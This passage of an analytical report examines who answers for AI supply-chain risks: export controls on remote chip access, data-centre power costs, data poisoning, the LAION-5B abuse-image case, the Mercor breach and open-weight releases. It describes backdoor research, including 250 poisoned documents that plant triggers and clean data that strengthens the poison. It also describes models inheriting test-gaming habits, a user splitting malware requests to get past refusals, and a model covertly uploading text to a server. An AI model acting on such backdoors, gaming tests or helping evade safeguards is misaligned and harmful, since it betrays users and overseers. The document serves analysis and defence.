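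The department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, closed this route with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. NVIDIA's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Google's deal with SpaceX, by comparison, covers about 110,000 chips.

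The rule affects several companies along the chain:

- **Chip suppliers** have to ask who a data centre's customers are. A data centre's refusal to answer is a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before going ahead, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).
- **Data centre operators** need a licence if they start serving restricted customers later, even if they didn't import the chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that there is no exception for American companies' foreign sites.
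- **Developers** may have to tell their landlords who their own customers are. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a licence is also necessary when a permitted tenant uses the chips to train or supply models for restricted companies.

This discourages deliberate ignorance, because a supplier can't defend itself by saying that nobody told it anything. But some evasion remains possible. The bureau adds up a customer's computing within one data centre, or across data centres that share their work. A restricted company could apparently rent 700 H100s at each of ten separate sites for unrelated jobs. If it combined the chips for one training run, the sites would count as linked, but the ten operators might never find out.

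The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. According to WilmerHale, the bureau had previously advised that selling computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill to give itself the missing authority. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) reported that this bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House of Representatives in January 2026 but in July still needed a Senate vote. By early December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders had agreed to add other restrictions on remote access to the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass.

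Eastland also reports that NVIDIA will require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track the location of its chips. NVIDIA and other companies had earlier argued, through an industry group, that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. NVIDIA changed its position while Congress was preparing to make tracking compulsory and senators were questioning its chief executive about smuggled chips. The company evidently had more power to set conditions for its customers than it had been using.

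The November rule is still far from what Heim and colleagues proposed. It restricts customers according to where they are based, so an American developer could do a reckless training run in Texas without triggering it. Heim and colleagues wanted the largest domestic customers checked too, for safety. The rule also formally removes an export control on model weights that the Biden administration introduced but nobody enforced.

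### Memory chips and electricity bills

Purchases on the scale of Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments can also affect everyone else who needs the same goods.

Data centres use the same kinds of memory chips as phones and laptops. If data centres buy enough of the supply, phone makers have to charge more or make fewer phones, which most hurts people who can only afford a cheap one.

Data centres raise electricity bills in two ways, according to *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, an analysis from the University of Pennsylvania's Kleinman Center. Utilities build new power lines and substations for the centres and spread the cost over all customers, and the extra demand pushes up the market price of power.

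The second effect can be very large. PJM, which runs the wholesale electricity market for 13 US states and Washington, DC, uses auctions to pay power plants to be available when needed. The Blaze's *The dirty secret behind Big Tech’s data center boom* (2026), an opinion column critical of the industry, cites an estimate by PJM's independent market monitor that data centres accounted for $9.3 billion, or 63%, of the increase in revenue from the auction for 2025–26. Not all data centres do AI work, so AI developers are responsible for only part of that sum.

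### What developers have promised to pay

In February 2026, Anthropic promised in *Covering electricity price increases* to pay for the electricity price rises its data centres cause for consumers. Under the main terms, quoted in Willison's *Covering electricity price increases from our data centers*, Anthropic will pay the full cost of the grid upgrades its data centres need and try to bring enough new generation online to supply them. Until that generation is available, the company will work with utilities and outside experts to "estimate and cover" its data centres' effect on prices.

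In March, leading AI and technology companies joined a White House pledge to "build, bring, or buy" the power they need. Boak and Daly (2026) report in *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* that 23 governors and at least 187 companies had signed by late July. The pledge is not binding, and Boak and Daly found it unclear whether consumers would save anything.

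OpenAI followed in November, promising to pay the full cost of its electricity and of the infrastructure needed to supply it, according to Gairola's *OpenAI Pledges to Shield American Households From AI Data Center Power Costs*. It will also give financial guarantees before major spending begins, so that other customers don't have to pay for power lines to a campus that is never finished. These guarantees are useful because OpenAI has already dropped a large expansion in Texas. But paying its own bill does not compensate its neighbours if its demand raises the market price of electricity.

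Anthropic's promise does cover that increase, but the amount is hard to calculate. Suppose a region has 600 megawatts to spare, two developers each open a 500-megawatt campus, and other customers' bills rise by $100 million a year. Either campus alone would have fitted within the spare capacity, so each developer can argue that its own campus was harmless, while critics can argue that bills would not have risen without it. Estimates of either company's effect anywhere from zero to $100 million are defensible. Splitting the increase in proportion to each campus's share of the new demand would give $50 million each, but the developers would have to agree on that method in advance.

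It is also unclear how far a promise about "our data centers" extends when a developer rents part of a building with many tenants. The landlord pays the utility, and each tenant may assume that the landlord or another tenant has dealt with the problem.

Legislation could settle some of these questions. In September 2026 the House voted 417–3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which sets a standard under which data centres of 100 megawatts or more would pay the full extra cost of the grid upgrades they require. Tom's Hardware's *House passes act to make AI data centers pay for grid upgrades* points out that state regulators would only have to consider adopting the standard, and Gairola reports that the Senate blocked the bill in October. The Blaze's column objects that data centres paying for new equipment would still not pay a fair share of the existing grid's costs. Oregon's stricter 2025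 law covers sites above 20 megawatts. Tom's Hardware reports that the law has raised data centres' electricity bills by 30% and lowered residential power costs by 1.3%. Binding rules can evidently shift costs back to data centres, though each household saves little.

### Safety risks and economic costs

Higher phone prices are an economic cost, and so are higher electricity bills for most households. The theft of model weights is a safety risk, because a thief could use the model to hurt people. Renting chips to a customer that intends to build weapons with them is also a safety risk.

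Some of the market's economic effects can become safety risks. If demand for power outgrows supply, it may cause blackouts, which endanger people who depend on medical equipment at home. A family that can't pay its power bill may go without heating. OpenAI's agreement for a planned campus in Georgia lets the utility cut the campus's supply by up to 1,000 megawatts when demand is high. This does more for safety than a refund would, because money paid later can't restore power during a heatwave. Expensive chips may also make it harder for independent researchers to test developers' models.

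Money can make up for most of the harm of a higher electricity bill, so it is reasonable to let a developer cause the increase and pay for it. But when lives are at risk, the developer should help prevent the harm, for example by using less power during shortages.

### Does a developer answer for the rest of the market?

People who want to limit the developer's responsibility can argue that buying something is not wrong. Anyone who buys a house in a popular town makes houses there slightly more expensive, and nobody expects them to compensate the other buyers. High prices also encourage manufacturers to build more factories, which may eventually make memory cheaper for everyone. If the price of power is unfair to households, changing it is the regulators' job. And a developer that voluntarily paid for its effects would be at a disadvantage against rivals that didn't.

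The opposing argument is that a company committing hundreds of billions of dollars differs from an ordinary house buyer because it can foresee its effect on prices, can choose where and when to use power, and profits from the expansion. Households can't stop using electricity or move to another grid. Young's view that people share responsibility for the processes they take part in supports this argument, as does Anthropic's offer to pay.

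The case for a developer paying is strongest for grid upgrades. A power line to a new campus is a real cost that the campus creates, and other customers pay for it only because of how utilities set their charges. The developer's duty is weaker when its demand raises market prices, because sellers gain what buyers lose. That duty grows with the developer's share of demand and with how badly people need what they can no longer afford. This would justify helping poor households near a data centre with their bills before compensating everyone who buys a new laptop.

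A developer's spending can also help other companies that are less careful. Its long leases persuade investors to build data centres, and if it leaves or needs less space, the landlord may rent the same chips to someone who uses them for cyberattacks. The developer made that capacity possible and could foresee in general terms that others would use it. But it doesn't choose the next tenant, has no relationship with it, and often can't learn who it is. Under the UN's Guiding Principles, the later attack would not be directly linked to the developer's operations, products or services. The landlord has the contract and the power to refuse, so it has the duty to check the new tenant. The developer's duty is to remove its weights and credentials from the machines before it hands them back.

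## Who answers for risks in the data supply?

A developer can take in bad data, for example by scraping a website where an attacker has planted documents. It can also cause damage itself when its crawlers overload a website or its model's output ends up in another company's training data.

### How little poison it takes

Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that a model learns something its developer didn't intend. Attackers often aim to plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the trigger, so they can easily miss the backdoor.

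In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to attack language models of every size they tested. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 of these documents but worked with 250, which made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

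Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that teaches a model to be helpful and refuse harmful requests. The backdoor made a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, and using 100 times as much clean data made little difference to the attack's success. Developers often buy fine-tuning data from contractors. An attacker could get a job with one of these contractors, though the researchers say it is less clear how practical that would be.

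In the main experiment, the backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is more a nuisance than a danger, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers didn't check whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that commercial models go through, and in another of their tests, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. But the results undermine the obvious precaution of limiting each supplier's share of the data. A supplier limited to 1 per cent of the largest model's training text could still provide about 6,000 times as much text as the 250 documents contained.

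### When clean data strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. They told a small language model to answer only in German, then had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, a fresh copy trained on the mixture answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

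They suggest that a model can't tell from the poisoned lists whether German goes with the task (continuing numbers) or with the name. It settles on the task, which has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without German, so only the name is left to explain it. They express this in a simplified formula:

L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

L is the share of the hidden behaviour that appears when a user mentions the trigger. n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how alike they are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same kind of task). The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the name. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%, but it stays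 at 3% if the added examples are unrelated.

The effect can also involve dangerous behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of an assistant gaming its tests, each with an instruction that only passing the test mattered. Under that instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, meaning broadly harmful or hostile to people, compared with 4.3% before training. When 80% of the examples were instead normal answers under a normal instruction, the figure rose to 15.7%.

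These experiments fine-tuned two small language models on data the researchers designed for the purpose. The formula doesn't explain why very large amounts of poison sometimes work without clean data. Nobody has shown the effect in a full-scale training run, but if it occurs there, it would be a serious problem for any system in which each supplier checks only its own data.

### Who is best placed to screen data?

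Suppose one contractor delivers 5,000 poisoned examples and another delivers 100,000 clean ones. Each batch might pass a test on its own, with the backdoor appearing only after the developer trains on both. Neither contractor has seen the other's data, and the developer chooses the mixture, so the developer should be responsible for testing the result.

Unlike the developer, the contractor knows who wrote each example, so it can notice that one worker's examples all mention the same name. It should therefore answer for vetting its workers and for keeping intruders out. Clarke and colleagues suggest that developers remove features that identify a source, such as templates and tags, before they mix data from several sources, but they have not tested this.

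A site that hosts datasets can scan uploads for known problems and withdraw a bad file for all its users at once. But it can't predict what a developer will combine the file with. When a developer scrapes pages from the open web, there is often no supplier to share the work of checking them. The owner of a gardening website has no duty to make it safe for training AI, so a developer that copies the site without asking has to do its own checking.

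### Illegal images in LAION-5B

An older case shows what happens when everyone leaves checking the data to someone else. The non-profit LAION compiled LAION-5B, an index of more than five billion links to images on the web, with their captions. Developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the index contained links to images of child sexual abuse. Thiel found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023).

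*Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) reports that LAION had taken the links from Common Crawl, whose director said it was "incumbent on" LAION to filter them. LAION knew of the danger by 2021, when its lead engineer wrote in a public chat that the team had tried to remove links to illegal pictures but could not guarantee it had found them all.

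LAION's filter relied on keywords and a machine-learning model. In the interview *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), Thiel said LAION could have removed every known abuse image while assembling the index if it had worked with a child-safety organisation. These organisations keep lists of hashes, digital fingerprints that identify an image without anyone having to look at it.

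Hugging Face, the site that offered the dataset for download, also received a warning in August 2022, when a user flagged an entry whose caption suggested child abuse. Seven months later, an engineer who had worked on the dataset replied that the link was dead and that they had removed the entry anyway. Hugging Face told 404 Media that it scans what users upload, but that a dataset of links is harder to check because the images are stored elsewhere.

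The developers had better information than the host. LAION's index included an estimate of how likely each image was to be sexually explicit or otherwise "not safe for work", and most of the abuse images that Thiel found scored above 90%. Developers of early Stable Diffusion models trained on high-scoring images anyway. Excluding them would have removed little of the data. When LAION later made a version without anything that scored above 45%, the index shrank by only about 3%. Google was more careful with an earlier LAION dataset. An audit found pornography and racist slurs in it, and in 2022 Google decided not to release the image generator it had trained on that data.

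Stability AI, the company best known for Stable Diffusion, said that another firm, Runway, had released the version in question, and that Stability AI's own models used a filtered part of the LAION-5B dataset. But Stability AI had helped to shape the dataset, so it had more opportunity than most users to ask for better checks.

LAION could have prevented the problem most easily, because one check during assembly would have protected everyone who used the index. The developers share responsibility because they chose what to train on and had LAION's scores. Hugging Face is less responsible for the original mistake than for the slow response to a specific warning.

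LAION withdrew the dataset as soon as it heard of Thiel's findings and released a cleaned version eight months later. It compared the index with about 16 million hashes from child-protection groups and removed 2,236 links, many of them probably dead (LAION, 2024). It concluded that filters alone were not reliable enough. LAION hid these deletions among tens of millions of others, because otherwise anyone could have found the links by comparing the two versions.

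Recalling the models was harder. Runway took Stable Diffusion 1.5 off Hugging Face in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), but many people already had copies on their own computers.

Thiel could investigate LAION-5B only because it was public. Most commercial developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't find mistakes in it. These developers therefore have a stronger duty to check the data themselves.

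### What Mercor's customers could have checked

The March 2026 attack on the data contractor Mercor was a theft rather than a known case of poisoning, and it began outside the company. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), hackers first compromised Trivy, a security scanner, which gave them the login details of someone who maintained LiteLLM. They then published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which were available for about 40 minutes. Even a thorough inspection of Mercor might not have led a customer to Trivy.

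Mercor confirmed that the LiteLLM attack had affected it along with thousands of other companies (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The widely repeated figure of four terabytes of stolen data is unproven and comes from the hackers and from court filings. One lawsuit alleges that Mercor didn't require a second proof of identity at login, encrypt sensitive data, or limit who could see it. ComplianceHub (2026) notes that a standard security audit would cover such basic precautions. Mercor disputes the claims in the workers' lawsuits.

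If the allegations are true, an audit could have shown Mercor's customers that a break-in would do a lot of damage, even if it couldn't have predicted the attack on LiteLLM. Press reports don't reveal whether the customers asked for one or what security their contracts required. According to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), the workers allege that Mercor monitored their computers and that clients received the resulting data. A developer that asks a contractor for screenshots of people's work should expect that someone may steal them, and it can reduce that risk by asking for fewer.

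Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely after a data breach, according to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026). Anthropic did not immediately reply to WIRED's request for comment. In July, Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers and reported that Mercor had lost Meta. Mercor was nevertheless in early talks to raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its previous one. If investors will pay that much, losing one large customer is not much of a deterrent.

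An intruder in a similar break-in could also poison the data, since someone who can copy a contractor's files may be able to change them. In the experiment with the German-speaking model, about 500 poisoned examples were enough once the researchers had added the clean ones.

### Do developers answer for data workers' conditions?

Mercor hires doctors, lawyers and other experts as independent contractors. Futurism describes very long shifts, contracts that end without warning, and workers who don't know whose model they are training. In November 2025, some workers accused Mercor of firing them and then offering them a different project at a much lower hourly rate.

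The low prices and short deadlines that the OECD warns about are one reason to hold buyers responsible, but there are others. A developer also decides when a project ends, and if it insists on secrecy, the workers can't complain to it because they don't know who it is.

The argument has limits. A developer may pay a contracting firm generously without knowing how much reaches the workers. When several developers use the same firm, none of them sets its general employment practices. When Meta paused its work with Mercor, contractors on Meta's projects could not log hours, WIRED reported, although Mercor was trying to find them other work. A developer that supervises the workers too closely may also be treated as their legal employer, which gives it a reason to supervise them less.

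It is therefore reasonable to hold a developer responsible for the terms it sets. It can require a minimum rate of pay on its own projects, give notice before ending them, and open a complaints channel that doesn't reveal the developer's name. The contractor should answer more generally for how it treats its workers. The UN and OECD standards still require a developer that knows of serious abuse to use whatever leverage it has.

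### What records, audits and contracts can verify

A provenance record states where a piece of data came from, who has handled it and what they changed. Developers can combine these records with other checks, but each method has a gap.

| Check | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provenance record | Where the data came from, if the entries are honest | Whether the content is true or safe |
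| Stored hash | That a file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash | Whether the file was harmless to begin with |
| List of known illegal images | That an image matches one on the list | Whether an unlisted image is legal |
| Supplier audit | Which precautions were in place when the auditor looked | Whether they will stop the next attack |
| Contract | Who must report a problem and who pays for it | Whether the supplier is keeping its promises |
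| Test of the finished model | How the model behaves on the test questions | Whether it has a backdoor with an unknown trigger |

An attacker can replace the image behind an old link after a dataset's compiler has checked it. LAION recorded the hash of every image in early 2023, so a developer that downloads the images later can discard any that have changed. This check doesn't catch images that were already illegal in 2023 and haven't changed since.

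Links also make poor long-term records. About 30% of the links Thiel checked no longer worked, so a developer can't always use a list of web addresses to find out what a model learned from. To be able to investigate a failure, a developer needs to keep the data itself or at least its hashes, though it can't lawfully keep everything.

Contracts work best when they support the other checks. They can give a developer the right to inspect a supplier, or require the supplier to report a break-in within a day. A promise that the data is "free of malicious content" is much less useful, because the supplier often can't know whether it is true and may be too small to pay for the resulting damage. None of these checks can show how one supplier's data will interact with another's.

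### What crawlers cost other websites

Developers also impose costs on the sites they collect data from. The best-documented case is Wikipedia. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* reports that bandwidth use at the foundation, which runs the encyclopedia, has risen by 50% since January 2024, largely because of bots. According to The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, bots generate at least 65% of the foundation's most expensive traffic but about 35% of page views. On these figures, an average page view by a bot causes about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as one by a person.

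The difference comes from how the site stores its pages. People mostly read popular pages, and the foundation keeps copies of these on servers around the world that can deliver them at low cost. Crawlers also request obscure pages that nobody has opened for months, which the foundation has to fetch from its main data centres. They visit its bug tracker and code review site as well. Engineers have to block the worst crawlers to keep them from slowing the site down for readers.

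These figures date from 2025 and include all bots, not just those working for AI developers, so they don't show how much any one company costs Wikipedia. But responsibility is easier to assign here than for electricity prices. A developer controls its own crawler, can tell that millions of requests will cost the site money, and benefits from the pages. It can also easily avoid most of the harm by slowing the crawler down. Willison (2025) argues that there is no excuse for crawling Wikipedia at all, because Wikipedia offers its content as bulk downloads.

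Developers are harder to hold responsible when they hide their crawlers' identity or buy data from a firm that did the crawling. Buyers should at least ask such a firm how it collected the pages. Developers can also use a shared archive such as Common Crawl, so a site delivers its pages once instead of once for every developer. They then have to filter what they take, as the LAION case shows.

### AI-written text in later training data

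People publish text that AI models wrote, and crawlers collect it to train the next models. Often no one can tell where the text came from. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that different models can produce the same output, so the output alone doesn't identify its source. Watermarks, which are hidden patterns in the text, might help, but the paper describes reliable watermarking as an unsolved problem.

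Whether AI-written text harms later models depends on how developers use it. In laboratory experiments, models trained only on the output of earlier models gradually lose the rarer features of human writing, an effect called model collapse. This effect is much weaker when researchers keep the original human text in the training data. Developers also train on synthetic data deliberately, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5, so AI-written text is evidently not harmful in itself.

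A model may also pass on its habits through text that shows no sign of them, as the German-speaking model did through lists of numbers. Clarke and colleagues cite other research in which models passed on backdoors and a tendency to cheat on tasks, and filtering the content did not reliably prevent this. But both models generally need to have started from the same parameters, so the risk is greater when a developer trains one version of its model on another version's output than when it scrapes text by a rival's unrelated model.

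A developer that generates its own synthetic data controls the whole process and should answer for the result. Responsibility for AI-written text on the web is more widely shared, because many models produce it and their users decide whether to publish or label it. A developer that trains on this text is best placed to protect its own model, for example by giving more weight to sources with known human authors. The companies whose models wrote the text could help by letting others check whether a passage came from their models, but doing this by storing everything the models write would create a new privacy risk for users.

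## Who answers once a model runs on someone else's platform?

AI developers get compute and data from other companies, and often distribute their finished models through other companies too. The distribution route determines how much of a model's use the developer can still see and stop.

### Four routes to the user

A developer can offer a model through its own website or programming interface, sell it through a cloud company's catalogue, supply it to a firm that builds a product around it, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Contracts differ, but the powers usually divide like this:

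| Route | Who sees the logs? | Who sets the filters? | Who can cut off a user? | Who can withdraw the model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's own interface | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, for everyone at once |
| Cloud catalogue | Cloud company, developer or both | Developer, with additions by the cloud company and the customer | Whichever company runs the service | Cloud company; the developer too, if its contract allows |
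| Another firm's product | The firm; the developer sees at most the requests the firm sends it | The firm, on top of the developer's | The firm; the developer can only cut off the whole firm | Developer, by ending the firm's access |
| Downloaded weights | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy, who can also remove the developer's safeguards | Whoever runs the copy | Nobody, for copies that people already have |

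Logs can reveal misuse that filters miss. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Disrupts Russian, North Korean, and Chinese Hackers Misusing ChatGPT for Cyberattacks* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking user who used a small number of ChatGPT accounts to work on malware. The model refused direct requests for malicious code, so the user asked for harmless-looking pieces and put them together. A filter that judged each request separately would probably have allowed them. OpenAI noticed that the user kept returning to the same code across conversations and banned the accounts.

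In a cloud catalogue, whether the developer has such logs depends on which company runs the model. Anthropic runs Claude itself for customers who buy it through Microsoft's catalogue, so it keeps much of its control there. In Amazon's catalogue, Amazon runs Claude on its own machines, and Anthropic can't see customers' prompts or logs. NVIDIA likewise offers a trial of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, under NVIDIA's own terms of service (NVIDIA, 2026). NVIDIA can cut off trial users, but Moonshot probably doesn't know they exist.

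When another firm builds a product on the developer's model, the developer's powers are often too broad to use. Suppose a doctor in one of the 100 hospitals uses the note-taking product to invent records for an insurance fraud. The software firm can block that doctor, but the developer can only cut off the software firm, which would cut off all 100 hospitals. A contract can help by making the firm attach an anonymous code for each user to the requests it sends. The developer could then report a suspicious user without learning who they are.

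A model can also reach users through a combination of these routes. According to Fortune (2026), the start-up Cursor used Moonshot's Kimi model to help build its coding agent, Composer 2. Moonshot's choices about Kimi affect programmers who use Composer 2, but those programmers deal only with Cursor.

### How developers and customers lose sight of each other

Schnurr (2026) examines this problem in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, written for CERRE, a think tank on regulation. He considers firms that make AI products for sensitive uses such as recruitment and medicine. Under EU law, these firms are expected to manage the risks of their products, so they need information about the products' components.

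In one of his scenarios, a firm builds a product on a model it uses through a cloud company, which also offers tools for adapting the model. The firm has a contract with the cloud company but perhaps none with the model's developer or with the supplier of the data used to adapt the model. It may also connect the product to documents that the product searches before answering. The firm might adapt the model only once, while the documents change every day. If the product starts giving bad answers, the developer can't see the documents, and the firm can't tell whether the developer has changed the model. The cloud company is in contact with both but may not understand the product well enough to know what to pass on.

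The problem is worse when the product is an agent. Schnurr describes a financial adviser made up of several agents that analyse data, plan trades, carry them out and assess the risk. Each agent may use a different developer's model, and together they may behave in ways that no developer saw when testing its own. The agents also call outside web services, such as search engines. A search company may not know that its results feed into a high-risk product, because the connection lasts only as long as the search.

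Suppose an AI recruitment agent looks up a job applicant, finds a news story about a criminal with the same name, and rejects the applicant. The search company had no reason to expect this use and no practical way to prevent it. The firm that built the agent chose to let it search, so the firm should answer for the mistake. It can restrict which services the agent calls and record what each one returns. Without that record, investigators may be unable to reconstruct the decision, because the page may have changed since.

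Schnurr compares two ways of getting information to the firm that makes the final product. Every supplier could deal with that firm directly, or each company could deal only with its immediate suppliers, which would collect what they need from their own. Suppose 50 firms build recruitment products on the same agent system, which relies on 20 suppliers. If each firm made agreements with the system's maker and all 20 suppliers, they would need 50 × 21 = 1,050 agreements. Passing information along the chain would take only 50 + 20 = 70.

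Schnurr prefers the chain, partly because a firm can't sign an agreement with a supplier it can't identify. This is practical, but information can lose accuracy at each handover, as Hopkins and colleagues found with explanations of models' decisions. Schnurr also suggests that suppliers should owe information only to firms they contract with directly for the high-risk product. This is fair to the search company but less convincing for a model developer that sells through a cloud catalogue, because the developer may know more than anyone about the model's faults and yet have to share only what the cloud company has negotiated. CERRE's members include Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow rule, though Schnurr states that members bear no responsibility for the paper.

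Some of his other proposals would reduce the gap. Developers could publish general information about each version of a model, so customers would not have to ask for it. They could show sensitive details, such as security flaws, to a trusted third party that checks them and reports the result to the customer.

### Does releasing the weights end a developer's duties?

The UK AI Security Institute notes that developers of closed models can detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge, control who has access, and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights immediately and permanently loses these options, which make up most of its power over the model. If nobody has a duty to do the impossible, that developer would seem to have few duties left.

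Norhashim's *AI Governance Roundtable #1* reports on a discussion in Singapore where people from industry, government and universities offered two analogies for limiting a developer's responsibility. Some compared developers to suppliers of raw materials, who answer for the general quality of what they sell but not for every product made from it. Others compared them to universities, which don't answer for what their graduates do. Participants also suggested that openness could lower a developer's liability, because others can then examine the model and the developer is no longer the only one who knows its flaws.

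The usual reply is that the developer chose to give up control. It could have delayed the release, removed some of the model's abilities beforehand or kept the weights private.

Misuse is also foreseeable, at least in general terms. The UK AI Security Institute warns that people can quickly and cheaply remove the safeguards from open-weight models. The institute and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released its weights. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or from attacking a simulated company network. On average it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese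 AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

The analogies are weaker than they look. Steel varies little from mill to mill, but models differ because their developers make different design choices, so a model is more like a car part than a raw material. A model, unlike a graduate, isn't responsible for its own conduct. Openness helps outsiders find flaws, but published weights are only a very long list of numbers and don't reveal what data the developer used.

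A developer is not responsible for everything people do with its model. A hacker who uses it to attack a hospital deserves most of the blame, and a firm that retrains it is responsible for its own changes, which can also alter the firm's legal position. Releasing a model openly also has benefits, including independent research and less concentration of power. It is still reasonable to ask whether the developer took adequate care before release, given what it knew or could have learned from testing.

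Some duties also continue after release, because the developer can still publish warnings and corrected versions. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* describes a fault in an open-weight model from Alibaba. Researchers at Cohere Labs found that the model tried to upload a line of text to an Alibaba server in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks. Other security firms reproduced the behaviour and thought it was probably an accident of training. Alibaba can't repair the copies people have downloaded, but it is best placed to find the cause and tell users how to block the uploads.

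### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can offer a model on its own platform before releasing the weights, as Moonshot did with its next model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced on 23 October 2026 that the model was available through the company's own apps and interface, with the weights to follow by 4 November. This gave Moonshot up to 12 days when it could watch how people used the model and still decide not to release the weights.

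*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot saw the model's hacking ability rise steadily late in training. It traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model learns from its successes and failures. Moonshot removed both from the version it planned to release but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

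Moonshot says it cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

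Moonshot's cuts reduced the score's rise from K3 to K3.1 Pro by about a sixth, from 57.2 points to 47.7. They doubled the share of tasks K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but a hacker using it would still succeed far more often than one using K3.

Colville concludes that filtering slows the growth of hacking ability but doesn't stop it while general programming ability keeps improving. The likely reason is that finding a flaw to exploit takes much the same skill as finding one to repair. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that K3.1 Pro scored highest of any open-weight model on the company's cybersecurity tests and refused no questions on safety grounds.

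In its defence, Moonshot says it doesn't want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The company says K3.1 Pro is weaker at hacking than closed models that have been public for at least three months. It adds that open models help defenders, such as teams checking software that nobody has reviewed for years.

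How far K3.1 Pro lags behind depends on the test. Colville puts it only three points behind Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one benchmark. But IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reports that it scored 74.7 on ExploitBench and 20.7 on ExploitGym, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 and 42.4.

Moonshot's standard has some merit, because a gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. But an open model is more dangerous than an equally capable closed one, since nobody can monitor all its users or cut them off. The standard will also permit ever more dangerous releases if closed models keep improving. Moonshot could point out that DeepSeek's open model scored 85.7% on the same test, so hackers already had something better. The release may therefore have done less harm, but Thompson would not accept that as an excuse, because DeepSeek could say the same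 about Moonshot.

Developers can't easily remove hacking ability from a good programming model, so their greatest power is deciding whether to publish its weights. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it released GLM-5.3. China's government has proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, so companies have to consider possible legal restrictions as well as ethics.

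### Model hosts and registries of agent tools

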